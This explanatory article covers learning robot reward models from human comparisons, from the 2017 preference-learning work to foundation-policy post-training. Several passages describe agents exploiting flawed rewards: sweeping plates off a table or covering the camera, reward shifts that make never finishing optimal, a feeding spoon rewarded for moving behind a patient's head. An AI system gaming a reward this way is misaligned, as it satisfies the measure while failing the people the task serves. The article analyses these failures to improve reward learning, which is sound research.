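# Learning reward models from human comparisons, and what carries over to robot foundation policies

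## Why people compare behaviours instead of writing a reward

Learning from human comparisons trains a machine on a task that people can recognise when done but struggle to define. People watch two short recordings of the machine's behaviour and pick the better one. A program fits a scoring function, the reward model, to many such answers, and a learning algorithm then changes the machine's behaviour until it scores highly. Robotics researchers were trying versions of the idea by 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated it at scale on simulated robots and Atari games. Engineers have since applied the method to chatbots and, more recently, to physical robots that run on large pretrained models.

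### Policy, trajectory and reward

A robot arm clearing a table receives an observation many times a minute (a camera image and readings of its joint angles) and responds to each with an action, a set of commands to its motors. The policy is the model that chooses the action from the observation. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions from one full attempt at the task. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as a second or two of reaching for a cup.

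Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. After each action the robot receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total tends to rise. In symbols, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(o_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $r(o_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ on observation $o_t$, the factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the attempts the policy would produce. Almost everything the algorithm has to go on about the designers' wishes is in $r$. If $r$ is slightly wrong, the algorithm pursues the slightly wrong thing with the same diligence.

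### Where hand-written rewards go wrong

Christiano and colleagues open with the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensors, but no sensor measures whether the table is clear. Suppose a programmer instead gives the robot one point for each object that the camera stops detecting on the tabletop. An arm could collect every point by sweeping the plates onto the floor or by holding a tray in front of the lens. The fault is in the reward, and adding a penalty for broken plates would not fix whatever else the programmer forgot. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the same research, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) warn that a goal that is even a bit wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour.

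Sometimes a hand-written reward does work, and it is instructive to see what one looks like. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the other announcement, prints a formula that makes a simulated one-legged robot do backflips:

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,v + 0.05\,s)$$

Here $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ the height of the body, $v$ a sum of motor commands multiplied by joint velocities, and $s$ the speed of backward travel. The researchers spent two hours on this formula. The robot did flip, but they found the flip much less elegant than the one they got from about 900 human comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. This is more an illustration than a measurement, because it covers a single movement and the people judging elegance had built the comparison method. Still, nobody would arrive at the 0.05 by thinking about what a backflip is, and the formula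 has no term for landing upright.

The same complaint predates deep learning. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) observed that in many real domains, numerical rewards are not readily available, or people set them arbitrarily because the algorithm needs a number.

### Why not demonstrate, or give marks out of ten?

A designer who cannot write the reward could instead show the robot what to do. This is imitation learning, which starts from recorded pairs of observation and human action. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two uses of such recordings. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the recordings and then trains the policy on that reward.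 Both need somebody who can perform the task, and there may be no such person for a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Demonstrations are also expensive to collect, and they contain the demonstrator's mistakes.

Judging a task takes less skill than performing it. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment with Deep TAMER, a system that learns from a person's running approval or disapproval. The human trainers also did the task themselves, and the trained agent outperformed them. The trainers were not comparing pairs of clips, so the result supports judging over demonstrating but does not show what form the judgement should take.

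A person who scores clips out of ten has to apply the same standard across hundreds of clips, and may score similar clips differently as the day goes on. A person comparing two clips only has to judge one against the other. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. They also tested whether comparisons lose too much information by replacing the person with a program that knew the true reward. On the robotics tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to each clip's true total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The case for comparisons is therefore strongest for tasks with continuous movement, which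 are the most relevant to robots.

A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. Recovering a graded score from many comparisons requires a statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other.

People fit a reward model because no one has time to watch a robot and reward it live throughout training. Christiano and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The reward model provides the reward when the person is absent. In their experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

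### The work before 2017

The earliest of these systems came out of swarm robotics, where an engineer knows what the swarm should achieve but not what any single robot should do, and so can hardly demonstrate it. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) proposed that the robot show a behaviour and an expert rank it against earlier ones. The algorithm summarised each behaviour by the share of time the robot spent in each kind of sensor-and-motor state, fitted a weight to each state so that preferred behaviours got higher totals, and used the totals to search for the next behaviour to show. In a simulated maze, with a programmed rule in place of a human expert, it reached the goal after 39 showings on average, against 140 for a search that consulted the expert about every candidate. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose each new behaviour for how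 useful the expert's answer was likely to be, which reduced the number of rankings needed to a couple of dozen on two small test problems. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli) also used an automated expert, but showed it brief snippets that began from the same state rather than whole attempts. Fürnkranz and his co-authors instead ranked the individual actions available in a given state.

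Christiano and colleagues mainly scaled up Akrour's approach and used it with real people. Akrour's group had worked on small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and had assumed that the score was a weighted sum of features. The 2017 system used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and it handled simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and games observed as raw images. Its segments lasted one or two seconds and did not have to start from the same state, so nobody needed to reset the environment to an exact configuration before asking for a comparison. The short clips helped the experiments gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's had, with less than ten times the human effort. Contractors supplied most of the human answers, working from a one- or two-sentence description of the task. On many of the tasks,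 the trained agents performed nearly as well as agents that had access to the true reward.

### Robot foundation policies

In 2017 each policy was trained from scratch on one task, whereas developers now pretrain a robot foundation policy on data from many tasks, and usually many robots, and then adapt it to particular jobs. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines VLAs by their starting point, a large vision-language model (VLM). A VLM is pretrained on images and text from the web, takes both as input and produces text. A VLA uses its VLM to interpret the camera image and an instruction such as "put the red mug on the top shelf", and produces robot actions.

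To get from text to movement, Google's RT-2, an early VLA, treats actions as if they were words. Its developers divide each continuous motor command into a fixed set of bins, give each bin a token (the unit of text that a language model predicts), and train the model on web data and robot trajectories together, so that it predicts the next movement the same way it predicts the next word. According to Shao and colleagues, RT-2 coped better than its predecessor with new objects and unfamiliar instructions, and could pick out the smallest object in a group. Other designs, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, add a separate component to the VLM to generate smooth continuous motion. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* that nearly all the leading VLAs build on a pretrained VLM.

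In the robot part of the pretraining, the model learns by imitation. People operate robots through a task, often by remote control, and the model learns from the recordings to output the action the person took, given the image and the instruction. OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, learned from about 970,000 such demonstrations.

Newer models and new ways of adapting them have since appeared. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model of that name in November as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. A month earlier, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets outside developers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune the company's latest models on it.

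Imitation on this scale produces a capable policy, but it optimises how closely the policy's actions match the recorded ones, not whether the table gets cleared. If the arm carries a glass correctly for ten seconds but opens its gripper half a second early, nearly every action matches the demonstration, yet the glass breaks. Small deviations also add up, and once the arm has drifted into a position that no demonstrator occupied, the recordings don't show how to recover. Because the demonstrations are mostly successes, they also give the policy little information about which of its failures are worse than others.

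Closing that gap requires judgements of what the policy itself does. Developers introduce these during post-training, which covers any further training of a pretrained policy. Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a VLA from the Chinese company Meituan that learned from 15,060 hours of robot trajectories across 12 types of robot. In post-training, a person steps in when the robot goes wrong, and the developers pair the behaviour that the person replaced with the correction. The pair supplies a negative and a positive example, so a correction can act much like a comparison without anyone explicitly comparing behaviours.

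### Six conditions

The 2017 experiments tested the method in a forgiving setting, and a kitchen may not be as forgiving for a robot. The list below gives six features of that setting that bear on safety. They come from the paper and the announcements by OpenAI and by Leike and colleagues, none of which lists them together.

1. People can recognise better behaviour without specifying it: someone who could neither write a formula for a backflip nor steer a one-legged robot through one can still tell which of two attempts came closer.
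2. People can see what matters: whatever makes one clip better than the other is visible in the clips, and for this reason Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor torques, which no viewer could have seen, from their robotics tasks.
3. The judgements come from people: behind the reward model stands somebody who watched the clips and answered, as the contractors and the researchers themselves did in the runs with human feedback.
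4. The fitted reward agrees with people on behaviour it has not seen: since people judge only a sliver of what the agent does, the reward model has to score the remainder as they would have scored it.
5. New judgements keep pace with the changing policy: people go on comparing fresh clips throughout training, because a policy that improves also wanders into situations that the earlier comparisons did not cover.
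6. Failure during training is cheap and reversible: a simulated robot that lands on its head starts again at once with nothing broken, and the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice.

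## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model

The reward model in the 2017 system began with random weights, so its first scores were arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons, refitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, so the scores kept changing while the agent was learning from them.

### From two clips to a line of data

A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and gives one of four answers: the left is better, the right is better, they are equal, or "can't tell". Answers took three to five seconds on average. The dataset excludes "can't tell" answers and stores each of the others as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the first and second segments and the label $\mu$ divides one unit of preference between them. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu(1)=1$ and $\mu(2)=0$. If they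 answered that the clips are equal, each gets one half.

For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons were of behaviour from an untrained policy. The rest were collected at a decreasing rate during training, so that the reward model was usable early but still got data on newer behaviour.

Much of the goal reached the reward model through the contractors' written instructions. Contractors judging Hopper, a one-legged robot, read that moving the body to the right mattered most and that height only broke ties. Those judging Reacher, an arm that should hold its tip near a target, were told to rank a steady medium distance above a mixture of near and far. Those judging an Atari game had to play it for five minutes first. Rules this explicit are close to a hand-written reward, and they make the contractors' answers more consistent than those of people who decide for themselves what good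 movement is.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model $\hat r$ (the hat marks an estimate) gives a number to every observation and action. Adding these numbers over a clip gives the clip's summed reward. The Bradley–Terry model turns two summed rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

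The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $o^1_t$ and $a^1_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$ of the first clip. The exponential function makes both quantities positive, and dividing by their total gives a number between 0 and 1. The result depends only on the difference $d$ between the two reward sums, so the formula reduces to the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

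Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ so that the predicted probabilities match the recorded answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\mathcal D} \big[\,\mu(1)\log p + \mu(2)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, the sum runs over the set $\mathcal D$ of stored triples, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. For a clear preference, one of the two terms is zero and the loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice.

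If two clips have summed rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0, so the model predicts a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$ that the person prefers the first. The loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$ if the person picks the first clip and $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$ if they pick the second.

The fitting program then changes the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. After a disagreement, it pushes the first clip's score down and the second's up with a strength of 0.731, the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. After an agreement, it pushes the other way with a strength of only 0.269. Every step of a clip gets the same push because the formula contains only the sum over steps. A single comparison therefore does not show which moment decided it. The network can learn that only from many comparisons in which the same kind of moment appears in otherwise different clips.

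People also press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, one slip on an obvious pair produces an enormous loss, and the program would distort the scores to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability from $\hat P$ to $0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$. In the example, 0.731 becomes 0.708. The change is small there, but it grows with the gap between the clips:

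| Lead of the first clip | Probability of preferring it | Loss if the person picks the second | Probability with 10% random answers | Loss if the person picks the second, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.313 | 0.708 | 1.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 3.049 | 0.907 | 2.379 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 10.000 | 0.950 | 2.995 |

However lopsided the pair, a contrary answer now costs at most about 3.

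### The zero and the scale of the reward

Adding 0.1 to the reward of every step in two 25-step clips raises their sums from 2.0 and 1.0 to 4.5 and 3.5. The difference is still 1.0, so the probability is still 0.731 and the loss is the same. When both clips have $k$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to each step adds $kc$ to both sums, which leaves their difference unchanged. Comparisons of equally long clips therefore don't determine the zero of the reward.

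This is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, but it can reverse the goal if attempts end when the task is done. Suppose a robot should clear a table quickly and the right reward is −1 per step. Finishing in 20 steps earns −20 and dawdling for 100 steps earns −100. Adding 2 to each step changes the totals to +20 and +100, so the robot now does best by never finishing, although both rewards fit the human answers equally well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe this reversal in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and report that it arose dramatically in their experiments. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by giving all episodes a fixed length, though their stated reason was that an episode that stops when the robot falls over gives away part of the task. If a physical robot stops when it has finished, the designer has to set the reward's zero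 point using something other than the comparisons.

The answers do constrain the scale. Doubling every score raises the lead in the example to 2.0 and the probability to 0.881. The scale therefore depends on how consistently people answer. When 73 people in 100 choose the first clip, the best fit puts the clips 1.0 apart, and when 88 do, it puts them about 2.0 apart. As a result, a trivial difference that everybody notices can produce a wider gap than an important one that is hard to see. If people agree every time, a wider gap always fits better, so the scores grow until regularisation (a penalty on large weights in the network) stops them. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the fitted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the agent on them.

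### Choosing the clips

A single frame takes nearly as long to judge as a short clip, since the viewer first has to work out what is going on. For longer clips, judging time grows roughly linearly with length. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. They chose the shortest length at which this linear growth had begun, which for the robots was 1.5 seconds, or between 15 and 60 steps depending on the task. In the Atari game Qbert, short clips may have been too confusing to judge.

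The 2017 system fitted an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the answers, and gave the agent the average of their normalised scores. The three scores tend to differ where the answers don't determine what the reward should be. The system therefore drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three predictions varied most.

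On some tasks, asking people about the pairs on which the reward models disagree most worked worse than picking pairs at random. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests that this happens because those pairs often show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, or rarely does. The answers improve the reward model across all possible behaviour, but contribute little where the agent is learning now. For example, if a robot has learned to reach the cup but keeps fumbling the grasp, another question about flailing in mid-air would do little to help it learn the grasp.

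### Designing questions for robots

A separate line of robotics research puts more effort into designing each question so that fewer are needed. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used a program to generate two new trajectories for each comparison instead of selecting them from recorded behaviour. The program chose trajectories that were consistent with the vehicle's physics and would make the comparison as informative as possible.

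The method is practical because the reward has a simple form. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, who build on it, write the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ as $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The features $\phi$ are a few quantities that an engineer chose, and the weights $w$ express how much a person cares about each. For a simulated car the features were distance to the lane, speed, heading and distance to other vehicles. The probability of an answer again follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The program keeps a large sample of weight vectors that might be the person's, and after each answer it lowers the plausibility of those that predicted the opposite. It chooses the next pair to solve

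$$\max_{\xi_A,\,\xi_B}\ \min\big\{\,\mathbb E_w[1-p(A\mid w)],\ \ \mathbb E_w[1-p(B\mid w)]\,\big\}$$

where $p(A\mid w)$ is the probability that someone with weights $w$ picks trajectory $A$, and $\mathbb E_w$ averages over the weights that are still plausible. Each term is the share of plausibility that one of the two answers would remove. Maximising the smaller term guarantees progress whichever answer comes. Roboticists call this volume removal.

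Solving that problem again for every question took between 79 and 189 seconds on Bıyık and Sadigh's five tasks, a long wait for the person answering. They instead prepared ten questions at a time, which cut the wait to between four and six seconds per question. But the ten individually best questions tend to be nearly identical. The most successful remedy they tried was to start with a larger pool, find the two most similar questions, delete the less informative one, and repeat until ten remained. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), Bıyık and Sadigh replaced such rules of thumb with determinantal point processes, a probabilistic way to pick varied sets.

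Ten people each answered 150 questions in the 2018 study, and about 70 were enough for sensible steering at a fixed speed. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons for each simulated robot. Needing fewer comparisons depends on the engineer's features, and the model can't learn about a quality that has no feature, however many questions people answer. Some answers were also problematic. One participant preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another considered some collisions near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The fitting procedure provides no basis for treating such answers as errors.

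Volume removal also has an odd flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing a person two identical trajectories is an optimal solution to it. Each answer then has probability one half under every weight vector, so either one appears to remove half of the volume, yet nobody learns anything. In practice the optimisation usually stops short of this solution, but it can still end up asking whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They replaced volume with information gain:

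$$H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb E_w\, H(q \mid w, Q)$$

Here $q$ is the answer to question $Q$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's. For identical clips, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If a question splits the plausible weights in half but any given person could answer it without hesitation, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Users found these questions easier in simulation and with a physical Fetch robot, and the program also learned the reward faster in simulation.

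Computed questions raise a safety problem that recorded clips do not. A physical robot, unlike a simulator, has to perform the trajectories being compared, and an informative pair may well include a dangerous one. Bıyık and Sadigh leave excluding unsafe inputs to further research.

### Do people add up rewards?

The formula for $\hat P$ assumes that a viewer prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues give a case where this looks wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car avoids crashing into the wall but gets scraped. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so the formula favours the first.

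They proposed that people judge by regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip fall short of the best available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[\,V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\,\big]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the total future reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from situation $s_t$. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the total from taking action $a_t$ first and behaving as well as possible afterwards. The difference between them is the action's regret, the reward lost by taking it. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that the difference in regret replaces the difference in summed reward.

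Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The two steps forward were the best available, so their regret is 0. After the two steps back, the goal is seven steps away and the best possible total is −2 − 7 = −9 instead of −5, so their regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people prefer the approaching robot with probability 0.982, which is surely closer to what viewers would say.

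Knox and colleagues also compared what the two models could recover in principle. They considered the case of infinitely many answers to every possible pair, generated exactly as each model assumes. A model is identifiable if every reward that fits those answers has the same optimal policies as the true reward. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. The smallest possible regret is zero, and only optimal actions achieve it, so the highest-ranked clips show which actions are optimal.

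The summed-reward model fails this test in several settings, including the tasks of varying length in which adding a constant to the reward reverses the goal. It also fails when answers contain no noise. For example, a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability is better than a safe option worth 0, but it is worse if the win is only 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent viewer ranks the winning clip above the safe one and the safe one above the losing one, so the answers cannot show whether gambling is right. Inconsistent answers help here, because how often viewers prefer the worse clip indicates how far apart the rewards are.

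To see how people choose, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars, and asked them to compare short drives. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 answers from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, where guessing gives 0.69. Neither model predicts individual answers well, since a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of roughly 57%. With small sets of answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large sets, both models led to near-optimal driving, but the researchers had collected some of the data to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, the summed-reward model did worse than driving at random.

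The usual assumption describes people imperfectly, but it does less harm as answers accumulate, at least in a game small enough to cover thoroughly. But the regret model assumes that viewers can recognise the best action, which is doubtful for a robot with many joints. It also requires the fitting program to re-estimate the best possible behaviour each time the reward changes.

How people judge also depends on how someone asks them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people towards one model or the other. Displaying the computed sums or regrets worked, and so did training people in the chosen model. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. When people trained in one game had to apply the model in a new one, the effect vanished, possibly because the exercise was too tiring. The 2017 instructions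 look like an intervention too, because they told the Atari contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip, which is close to judging by summed reward. Even so, in the driving game Enduro, contractors tended to reward progress towards overtaking before the car had passed anyone.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a model between the two. The viewer adds up the reward in the clip and then adds a guess at what will follow if the policy on the screen carries on as it has been doing:

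$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\Big(\big[R(\sigma^1)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s^1_L,a^1_L)\big] - \big[R(\sigma^2)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s^2_L,a^2_L)\big]\Big)$$

$R$ is the discounted reward over all but the last of the clip's $L$ steps, $\hat Q$ is the guess at the reward from the last step onwards, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The viewer only has to extrapolate from what is on the screen and no longer needs to know the best possible behaviour. For example, a car heading for a wall gets a low score because it looks likely to crash.

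This model also yields a reason for choosing clips of middling length. If the viewer can watch $N$ steps in total and the guess about the future is off by at most $\nu$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in estimating a policy's value is no more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{L}{N}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)^{1/2} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

Longer clips increase the first term, because fewer of them fit into $N$ steps, but reduce the second, because the judgement depends more on what the viewer saw and less on the guess. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the guess keeps 96% of its weight after a 5-step clip and 61% after a 50-step one. On a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with the viewing budget, as the bound implies. But a program generated all of these preferences according to the model's assumptions, so the experiments don't show whether people judge this way. SP3O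 also trains the policy from the preferences without fitting a reward model.

### When a red box stands in for a large one

Even if we know exactly how people choose, their comparisons may not show why they chose. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every pair of clips, one shows the arm picking up a large red box and the other a small blue one, and people always prefer the large box. A reward model that scores redness fits these answers perfectly, but if the colours are swapped, it will choose the small red box over the large blue one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion.

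More data of the same kind does not fix this problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons on three simulated tasks, using a program that chose between options according to the true reward. The models were right on 93% to 98% of new pairs from the same source. But an arm trained on one of these learned rewards folded up and spun, and it reached its target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward.

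Their feeding robot shows how this happens. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the spoon's position along that line predicted preference as well as its distance from the mouth did. The fitted reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the patient's head. Test accuracy could not reveal this, because the spoon never went behind the head in the test clips either. Test accuracy measures agreement on familiar behaviour, but the safety of the 2017 setting depended on agreement about behaviour that nobody had judged.

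An ensemble offers limited protection. If red and large always go together in the answers, all three reward models may learn to reward redness, and their agreement will look like confidence. A comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would separate colour from size, but someone has to suspect that colour is a problem before asking for that comparison. Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input helped a great deal on the reaching task. That also requires knowing which measurements are irrelevant, and a camera image has no separate list of measurements to remove.

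Hwang and colleagues ask people for a reason along with the choice, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a pretrained language model to turn the reason into a vector $\psi$ and the task description into a vector $\theta$. A trainable network turns the trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$, and the reward is the product $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$. The method then splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

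$$\phi_\parallel(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_\parallel(\tau)$$

The reward splits accordingly into $r_\parallel$, the part along the stated reason, and $r_\perp$, the remainder. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to $r_\parallel$ alone, so the stated reason has to account for the choice. A second term, $(r_\perp(\tau_A) - r_\perp(\tau_B))^2$, penalises any difference in the remainder between the two trajectories, which keeps the model from using colour to explain the preference. A third term keeps $r_\parallel$ from becoming the whole reward. When reasons vary from pair to pair, a looser version that only requires the difference in $r_\parallel$ to outweigh the difference in $r_\perp$ works better.

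In the main test, a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the experimenters swapped the colours after training. On the picking task, a plain Bradley–Terry fit then ranked 54% of pairs correctly, barely above chance. Training on two tasks at once, with the large cube red in one and blue in the other, raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. When the reward model took camera images as input, the plain fit ranked only 17% of pairs correctly, which means that it mostly followed the colour. Adding reasons raised this to 71%. In the version without images, giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs was enough to reach 78%, so people would not have to explain every answer.

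These are large gains, but a program supplied both the preferences and the reasons, and each reason named something that had contributed to the preference. People may instead give a reason that merely sounds good, mention only one of three considerations, or not know why one movement looked safer. ReCouPLe would then tie the reward to the wrong feature, because it is designed to follow the stated reason. Hwang and colleagues name noisy reasons and the lack of tests on physical robots as limitations. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot decision-making. It attaches reason labels to comparisons of whole trajectories and adds the learned reward to an ordinary task reward.

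## Training an agent on the learned reward, first in simulation and then on real robots

Training an agent on a learned reward is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acted, the current reward model scored every step, and the learning algorithm adjusted the policy to score higher. The second cut pairs of clips from the new trajectories and sent them to people to compare. The third refitted the reward model to their answers. None of them waited for the others, so the agent learned from a recent version of the reward model while people judged its recent behaviour.

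An agent can learn bad habits if it starts training on a reward model that has hardly learned anything. For the Atari games, the researchers therefore collected 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's play and trained the reward model on them before the agent began to learn. Later they trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that answers about new behaviour kept their influence. On the robot tasks, the rate at which the researchers requested comparisons after $T$ steps was proportional to $2{,}000{,}000/(T+2{,}000{,}000)$, so it halved after two million steps.

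The moving reward also decided which learning algorithm they used. They chose policy-gradient methods, which change the policy in the direction

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A(o_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t\mid o_t)\Big]$$

The advantage $A(o_t,a_t)$ is how much better an action turns out than what the policy usually achieves from that observation. Each update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The average $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is over attempts by the current policy, so the algorithm needs fresh experience for each update and discards it afterward. This approach, called on-policy learning, wastes data, but it also discards the outdated reward scores attached to old experience.

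### Eight robot tasks and seven games

The researchers tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to grade the result. They compared training on human answers with training on answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Atari games display the score on the screen, so the researchers blacked it out.

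The eight simulated robot tasks ranged from balancing a pole to making a four-legged robot, Ant, walk. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as programmed ones, depending on the task. With 1,400 programmed answers, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. This is probably because the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually comes before success, so the agent gets positive feedback sooner.

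Ant learned clearly better from people's comparisons than from the program's. The contractors' instructions told them to put standing upright first, which guided the robot better than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright. However, each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight tasks, so small differences mean little.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 programmed answers were enough to match or come close to training on the true score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on programmed answers improved a lot but never reached that level. Human answers did about as well as the same number of programmed answers or slightly worse, and often only matched the results from 40% fewer programmed answers. Contractors made mistakes, disagreed with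 one another and worked at irregular hours, which bunched their answers around particular stages of training. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level.

In Enduro, by contrast, an agent trained on human answers did better than A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm, trained on the true score. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it learns almost nothing from the score, whereas people rewarded it for getting closer to doing so. But the agent trained on human answers only did about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm, trained on the true score. The human answers were useful because they made up for A3C's poor exploration, not because they described the goal better than the score does.

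The backflip, which took 900 comparisons and 70 hours of simulated practice, was one of three tasks that had no true reward. The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic, though it drove less reliably when the scenery changed. They made all the comparisons themselves and judged success by watching, so these results show what the method can do but don't measure its performance.

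### What happened when the questions stopped early

The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time, using programmed answers so that human error would not affect the results. The most revealing change was to collect all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the agent that maximised this part sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

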